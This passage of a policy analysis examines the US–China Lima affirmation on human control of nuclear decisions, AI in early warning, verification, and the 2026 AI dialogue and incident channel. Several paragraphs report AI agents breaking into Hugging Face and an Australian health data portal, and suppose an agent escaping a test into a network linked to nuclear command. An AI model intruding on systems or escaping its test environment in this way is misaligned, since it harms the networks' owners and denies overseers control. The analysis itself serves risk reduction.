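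Engineers would also struggle to train such a program well. States have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered using them in few other crises, so there is very little real data to learn from, as Shanahan notes. At least one Chinese expert shares this worry. Others warn that an adversary who knew how a model weighed information could show or hide things to mislead it.

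### Two alerts that count as one

An example with invented numbers shows how a person could stay in control and still be badly misled. If there were ten million ambiguous events, such as unexplained heat sources or radar echoes, and 1 in 100,000 were a real attack, there would be 100 attacks and 9,999,900 harmless events.

A sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events. Across 100 attacks and about 10 million harmless events, it produces 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a single alert is a real attack is about 1 percent. The sensor is very accurate, but nearly all its alerts are false because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

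A second sensor of the same quality that makes its errors independently would confirm about 98 of the 99 correct alerts but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. When both sensors raise an alert, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91 percent. This large increase is the reason for the US rule of dual phenomenology.

The jump depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one AI model processes both feeds and has learned to mistake an unusual space launch for an attack. It could make that mistake with the satellite data and then again with the radar data. If it makes the same error in both feeds every time, the second alert adds almost nothing. Even a small overlap does a lot of damage:

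| What the leader sees | How often a false alarm in one feed is automatically repeated in the other | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One alert | – | About 1% |
| Two alerts | Never (independent sensors) | About 91% |
| Two alerts | 1% of the time | About 47% |
| Two alerts | 10% of the time | About 9% |
| Two alerts | Always | About 1% |

The leader sees the same two alerts in each of the last four rows. If he assumes the sensors are independent, he will think an attack is about 91 percent likely when the true probability could be 1 percent. He would still make the decision himself, so he would be in control in the sense of the Lima text.

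In a crisis, an attack would be more likely even before any alert. If the starting chance were 1 in 1,000, a single alert would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack. A second alert that only repeated the first would not change that estimate, but leaders who believed the two alerts were independent would be almost certain that missiles were on the way.

Engineers could reduce the danger by using separate models, trained on different data, for the two feeds. It is not public whether either country would do so. The United States already fuses data from its ground and space sensors in one command system, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, but this does not mean a single AI model interprets all the data. Correll, whom the committee was considering as Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, also wanted to add data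 from "non-traditional sensors" to make warnings more accurate. This would help most if the new sensors did not make the same errors as the existing ones.

A high confidence figure can be very misleading, as a real case shows. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned the North American air defence command of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Its new radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, and the station corrected the report before anyone told the President. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* recounts the case from an article by political scientist Nathan Orlando in the journal *Survival*. One could also call the sensor in the example 99.9 percent reliable, because it mistakes only 1 in 1,000 harmless events for an attack, yet a single alert from it means a 1 percent chance of attack.

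Orlando adds that Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm, reasoned that an effective first strike would need far more than the five missiles on his screen. That expectation came from outside the warning system, so a sensor fault could not affect it.

### Deference when there is no time

China's leaders might have only a few minutes between a confirmed alert and the last moment to launch. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He also expects errors to spread from one connected system to another, and automation bias to make the effect worse. A leader in that position may have no independent reason to reject the recommendation, even with the authority to do so.

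This is a common objection to relying on human control alone. In discussions, scientific advisers to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and other catastrophic threats, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" for nuclear security, according to NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks also argues that AI's limitations in command and control persist under human oversight.

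AI could also reduce the pressure by giving leaders more time, as some Chinese analysts hope. Cotton has used the term "decision space" for a similar benefit. Whether the extra time makes a mistaken launch less likely depends on how leaders use it. They could have officers examine the raw data, or they could decide sooner.

A more detailed rule could require certain human checks before any launch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government develop policy and technical criteria for "exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop" (CNAS (2025)). The think tank evidently thought that the government's own, broader pledge still needed this work.

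### Orders given in advance

A leader can decide on a nuclear launch long before it happens. He might authorise a commander to launch if an attack kills the national leadership, or set a machine to launch once it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. He could then claim that a human had controlled the decision, because he chose the conditions himself.

That argument is much weaker for the machine than for the commander, because a commander can still look at the situation and refuse, whereas the machine only checks whether the conditions are met. The word "maintain" in the Lima sentence also suggests that control should last until the weapons are used. Even so, the text does not mention delegation, and it could easily have excluded an automatic trigger by requiring a person to give the order at the time.

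The 2022 US pledge rules out an automated launch trigger more clearly than the Lima text does, because it also covers carrying out the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima text names no office, so China could delegate the decision to a general without contradicting the text.

Advance orders appeal to a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. Orlando describes the main argument for an AI-based "Dead Hand" as certainty, since retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. He opposes the idea because automation also makes irreversible escalation more likely. China's leaders would probably be reluctant to delegate to any person or machine, given the strict control that Cunningham describes.

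### Attacks without nuclear weapons

The Lima affirmation does not restrict AI-enabled conventional or cyber attacks on the other side's nuclear forces or command systems, which may be its most serious omission for China. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate risk from AI in nuclear command.

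Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a country would feel more pressure to use its weapons. It would have little time to work out who was responsible, and the pressure would be greater if it planned to launch on warning. Chinese writers point to US cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme as a sign of what China might face. In 2021, a PLA Daily commentary warned that drone swarms could attack launchers, early warning systems and nuclear command. Other Chinese experts doubt this, because drones with conventional explosives cannot easily destroy reinforced silos or find launchers hidden in mountains.

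Beijing has its own reasons to avoid a ban. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese analysts write about using large numbers of cheap underwater drones at choke points to track missile submarines, which the United States depends on heavily.

The American version of this idea is called "left of launch", which means stopping a missile before it takes off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI tools used against Iran are now coming to the US nuclear arsenal. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the department for now. The New Republic may therefore be overstating the pace, but it is right that promises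 about a human in the loop do not cover such operations.

An adversary could also use AI to falsify the information that a leader receives. Both Shanahan and Chinese analysts warn that an adversary could fake video or audio of senior leaders during a crisis. A human would still have full control over the decision but would base it on events that had not happened.

### Command systems that serve both kinds of forces

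The Lima affirmation also does not cover AI that reaches nuclear command through systems shared with conventional forces. This could happen in China if the Rocket Force uses the same networks for its nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on a shared system during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war.

The boundary is also unclear in the United States. Shanahan explains that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a very large number of other military networks feed into nuclear command or could. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

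STRATCOM's leaders have favoured closer integration. Cotton said in autumn 2024 that AI superiority "allows for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which he saw as good for deterrence. Correll wanted US forces to provide "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". Ambiguity can deter an adversary by making an attack harder to plan, but it also makes it harder for both people and software to identify an incoming weapon.

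### The room Washington wanted for itself

The narrow text also suited the United States, which was planning to use AI for several of the steps the text left out. On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, Cotton said he wanted AI to help him give the President options in minutes instead of hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024). He described "terabytes of data" that would otherwise go unused, including intelligence on adversaries and reports on the status of his own forces. Humans would still decide what to do with the weapons.

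In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Cotton said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. He denied wanting AI to decide on nuclear war, as some critics had concluded from an earlier speech. His plan depended on the distinction in the Lima sentence between informing a decision and making it.

In the earlier speech he also called for research into the risks of errors that spread between AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions. But in March 2025 he told senators that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making. McGuire, who opposes a ban on AI in nuclear command, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex".

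The United States wanted the freedom to use AI in the other steps, but it had not asked for the freedom to remove people from them, which its 2022 pledge rules out. The Lima text therefore left room for more automation than the pledge did. Washington could have accepted a broader text based on that pledge without giving up its AI plans, so those plans alone do not explain why the text was so narrow.

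Some Chinese analysts see AI in US nuclear command as a threat to China's missiles and expect China to respond with forces that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

### Why verification is hard

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles and launchers. Software is much harder to check, because a government could replace a program after inspectors had seen it. To show that it was keeping the Lima affirmation, a government would have to prove that no automatic launch system existed anywhere in its forces.

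Even if inspectors watched an officer approve an alert, they could not easily tell whether the officer had judged the evidence or just accepted the computer's output. The two governments might not agree on which of these counted as a violation, because "human control" has no agreed definition.

Better proof would require access to warning software, communications links and launch procedures, the same access an adversary would need to disable or deceive the system. China reportedly raised a similar objection in Geneva, and the Pentagon would probably object to inspections of its own systems too. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that making the affirmation real would mean understanding how each military uses AI, which he called "obviously a well-kept secret".

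The two governments could still exchange partial evidence:

| Evidence | What it would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule listing the steps that require a person | What officers are supposed to do | Whether they follow the rule in a crisis |
| Testing standards, such as the highest acceptable false alarm rate | How reliable a system must be before use | Whether the system in use meets the standard |
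| A statement on whether separate software processes each sensor feed | Whether engineers have tried to avoid shared errors | Whether the statement is true |
| Accounts of past false alarms and how people caught them | That officers have rejected machine output | Incidents the government left out |
| An exercise in which observers see officers reject a false alert | That people can use the procedure | Whether the same procedure applies in wartime |

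Testing standards are probably the most practical of these. Because private companies develop so much AI, some testing standards are already public. That makes them easier to mention in an agreement than secret military programmes, according to a paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper also argues that militaries take years to absorb new technology, in answer to the common objection that AI changes too fast for agreements.

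The War on the Rocks article suggests adapting the "performance-based" and "technology-neutral" rules of civil nuclear safety, under which a regulator sets the required level of safety without prescribing the equipment. Washington and Beijing could similarly compare the failure rates they allow for warning systems without revealing how those systems work.

Either side could lie about any item in the table. But keeping several false accounts consistent for years is harder than publishing one false sentence, and intelligence agencies could check some of the claims. Because China has published much less than the United States, it would have to disclose more new information in a first exchange.

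### Is the affirmation worth much?

The affirmation did not require either government to dismantle a system, and a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decision could have published the same sentence. It is therefore only weak evidence of what either country plans to do. Perry World House describes an algorithm launching nuclear weapons on its own as a scenario governments find "relatively easy to disavow", but notes that they have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

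AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the more radical objection that nuclear use will always come down to political and military decisions, so AI will not play the role it has in films. If so, Biden and Xi ruled out something no leader would do. The argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to be alive to decide, but less so for those who fear that a first strike will kill them, because that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

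Defenders mostly accept that the text is limited. Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step" and say much work remains. An analysis published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a US group that favours a restrained foreign policy, describes human control as "a modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control talks. Shanahan calls the affirmation an important beginning but says the wider international consensus exists "in principle rather than in practice".

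The case for the affirmation as a norm depends on how it might influence people inside each government. A Chinese general who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to contradict a position that the foreign ministry has attributed to Xi. Because Xi's words carry great weight in the Chinese system, that could be a real obstacle, though Xi could remove it at any time. Diplomats also have an agreed sentence to start from, so they no longer have to argue over whether human control is desirable.

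The affirmation may also calm fears a little. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. The affirmation can reduce that risk only if each side at least partly believes the other, and neither has given the other much reason to trust it on nuclear matters.

On balance the affirmation is worth having, mainly because it required so few concessions and replaced a Chinese refusal with a public position. It probably does little to reduce the danger of nuclear war unless the two governments add to it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The main risk is that officials who believe Lima settled the question of AI and nuclear weapons may give less attention to the warning systems that shape what a leader believes before he decides.

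## Attempts to build on the affirmation

Biden and Xi affirmed a principle in Lima but set up nothing to apply it. Their governments could make it more useful by adding:

- a definition of human control, so that each knows what the other means by it
- a version that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the P5) accept
- a way to warn each other when an AI system malfunctions, before anyone mistakes the malfunction for an attack
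- exchanges between officers on how each military keeps people in charge of warning and launch.

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments have made formal progress only on the warning channel, and they have not publicly linked it to nuclear weapons.

### The Pentagon's single exception

In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Department of War concluded that China had shown no willingness to advance talks on nuclear risk reduction "except for affirming the need to maintain human control". The department thus treated the Lima affirmation as a real Chinese step on nuclear risk, and the only one. The American proposals of November 2023 had produced nothing, and China had suspended the consultations in 2024.

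The description of China as showing "no willingness" is fair when applied to the topics Washington asked to discuss. Beijing would probably answer that it had proposed a no-first-use agreement.

The sentence is also evidence of the Trump administration's own position. In Lima, Sullivan could not promise that the next administration would carry the affirmation forward, but a year later Trump's Pentagon cited it. The Pentagon cited it as something China had done, however, so the citation does not renew the American promise.

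Meetings between the two militaries would be the most direct way to compare practice. The department lists two groups that met in 2024 and could have done some of this. One met for the first time in June to improve mutual understanding of key terms in defence talks, and could in principle have discussed the term "human control". In October, the other discussed how to communicate more in times of high tension. The department does not mention nuclear command in its description of either group.

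Xi's agreement with Biden evidently did not make the PLA more willing to talk. The PLA rejected a meeting with the US defence secretary in November 2024, the month of the Lima summit. Late that year it ignored a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, for a call. The department suspects that China uses military contacts to reward or punish the United States and otherwise sees little value in them.

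In the preface to the same report, the Trump administration promised "a wider range of military-to-military communications" focused on strategic stability, a term that usually covers nuclear matters. There is little public sign of these communications so far. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). That account does not mention AI or nuclear weapons.

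American and Chinese officials also met quietly during 2026 to discuss a US allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The two governments therefore still talk about nuclear weapons, but arguing over an allegation is very different from explaining how officers check a missile warning.

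### Two accounts of the September 2026 summit

Shortly before Xi visited the White House on 24 and 25 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a dialogue for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. The political scientist Erica Lonergan describes that meeting in War on the Rocks (2026).

China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during their latest trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was new only in its format, since American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

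After the summit, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both lists, and Lonergan quotes from China's separate readout of the presidents' conversation. The table compares these passages.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
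| Stated purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Human control | Not mentioned | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but China kept "AI" in its own text.

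Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, but only China's readout included a sentence on human control. This reverses the roles of 2022 to 2024, when Washington was asking Beijing to endorse human control. The White House's omission doesn't necessarily mean the Trump administration had dropped the idea, because its list covered things the two governments had set up, and a general principle would have fitted poorly there.

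Lonergan says the Chinese sentence echoes Lima. The wording is similar, but in Lima the leaders affirmed human control over a decision, whereas the September sentence is about control over a technology. At the White House, Xi said both countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". That could mean only that people can stop a model that behaves dangerously. A military could meet that standard and still let AI judge whether a missile alert is real.

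The September sentence is broader than Lima's because it also covers conventional weapons and civilian systems. But it is narrower in another way, since an automatic launch trigger that used no AI would contradict only the Lima sentence.

### The exchange due in November

The new dialogue was slow to start. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning advised asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry was not in charge.

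The arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles both nuclear weapons and AI, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, but trade and finance officials have been running the dialogue. These officials can discuss how companies should test their models, but they probably do not know how the PLA Rocket Force handles a missile warning and are unlikely to have the authority to talk about it.

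Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The second topic could have led to military AI, but Bessent did not say it would.

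The Chinese media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave a more detailed agenda, citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side:

- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control
- which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do when a government fails to report one
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

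This agenda does not mention nuclear weapons either, but its first item would give the two governments practice in agreeing on definitions. They never agreed on a definition of "human control".

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the next meeting for the 27th. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still carried a note on 24 November that the exchange was due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place on the 27th.

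Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI when they met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. A conversation between presidents does not replace officials working through an agenda, though this one could be counted as an exchange in November.

### How a warning channel could work

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November.

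In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first need its own AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

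In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

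Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is one of the few people to connect the channel with nuclear weapons. She told VOA that if an incident affected a nuclear command system, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A channel run by trade officials is poorly suited to that unless the two governments link it directly to their militaries and presidents.

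The channel would be too slow to help with a missile alert, but it could help more with an intrusion that officials discover over hours or days. For example, if Chinese engineers found an American AI agent in a network connected to nuclear command, Washington could tell Beijing that the agent had escaped from a test. Beijing might not believe this, but without an explanation it would be more likely to assume that the United States was preparing a first strike.

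China's system for handling crises is another obstacle. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon, even though the two militaries already had a crisis line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States before the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A new line would not shorten that delay unless Xi authorised someone in advance to answer it.

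### What the Trump administration has said about human control

General Cotton's Senate testimony in March 2025, during Trump's first months back in office, continued the American policy but was not a commitment shared with China. Congress had already put its instruction on positive human action in the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024.

The administration came closest to restating the Lima affirmation after the Shenzhen meeting. On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ...".

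Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it also applies to conventional operations, as Cotton had wanted in 2024. It would still cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military operation, even though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. But it requires less, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The word "major" also leaves a gap, because an attacker might regard a cyberattack on a nuclear command network as a small operation, while the country under attack would not.

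China's account of the same meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

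| Statement | Who made it public | What it requires of humans | Nuclear weapons named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments, in matching sentences | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | China, in its readout | Control over AI | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China, through state media | Control over AI at all times | No |
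| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, on television | Involvement in military decisions made with AI | No |

Shenzhen was a step back from Lima because there were no matching readouts, although Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

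Trump also said at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and it's unclear whether he meant military AI. Before the September summit, he had said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

The Trump administration has neither withdrawn from the Lima affirmation nor repeated its wording jointly with China. Its officials have expressed support for human involvement in broader and looser terms, mostly in spoken remarks.

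### The other nuclear powers

Russia is the only P5 state that joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the Lima affirmation. A P5 statement would therefore depend mainly on whether Russia would join and whether the other four could agree on its scope.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference could have endorsed human control, as Britain, France and the United States had suggested in 2022. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft outcome document down to the treaty's most basic principles, but the conference still ended on 22 May without consensus. The shortened draft probably had little room for AI.

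Another opportunity came in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries. In a joint statement they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words the five powers had used in January 2022, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The main points that the Arms Control Association lists from the statement do not include AI or human control, although the summit was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence with Russia added.

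The promised dialogue weakens the Pentagon's December 2025 assessment, because China has publicly agreed to discuss nuclear risks with the United States. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts to their arsenals. This could be a real change, or Xi may have left the condition out of a short statement for a friendly occasion. Trump said on the same day that China was still asking him to give up 2,000 weapons.

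The leaders set no date for the dialogue and described no steps. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in touch at working level. Those officials could take up human control if their governments wanted, and would be better placed to do so than the trade officials who run the AI dialogue.

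### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

The most specific ideas for extending the Lima sentence come from outside government. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published American and Chinese proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to the Straits Times, the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

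Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

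Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. One side's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

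Jiang's most useful proposal is probably a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that without one, the two countries could use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Lima sentence has this weakness because it does not define human control.

The proposals would cover some cyberattacks on nuclear command, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But they deal with attacks that a machine starts. An American president could still order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear command, and a Chinese planner who fears that attack would find little reassurance in knowing that a person had approved it. A ban on all such attacks would do more to ease that fear, but both militaries would find it much harder to accept.

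The red lines would also place few limits on AI in early warning. Jiang's first red line rules out a machine that decides "independently", which does not cover software that only alerts a leader to an attack. A demanding definition of human control could cover such software, for example by requiring that an officer see the separate sensor readings. Without some exchange of evidence, the red lines would face the same verification problem as the Lima sentence, although a network intrusion leaves traces that the victim can examine.

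### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan compares the new dialogue and incident channel to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She thinks it is a mistake to judge the dialogue and channel as arms control, because they would not limit either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. She would instead judge them by whether they make an accidental war less likely.

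She takes her main example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The two countries also agreed in 1972 on measures to prevent incidents at sea. The hotline led to a 1987 agreement on permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about election interference.

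On this view, a weak start is normal, and two years without much progress after Lima is not necessarily a failure, since it took 24 years to get from the hotline to the centres. By the same comparison, the difficulty of verification is less damaging, because a hotline is useful even if neither side can inspect the other's software.

The Soviet comparison has limits, however. Moscow and Washington had just been through a crisis that frightened both. Lonergan mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, but that incident has not had a comparable effect on diplomacy. Soviet leaders also used their hotline, while Chinese officials have not answered theirs. Beijing may not see much reason to use the channel until a serious incident occurs.

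McGuire's case for small steps is less hopeful. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

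Lonergan acknowledges that governments can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. She also warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself. The US–China dialogue faces this danger, because officials could meet regularly to discuss model testing and announce each meeting as progress without anyone responsible for nuclear weapons ever attending.
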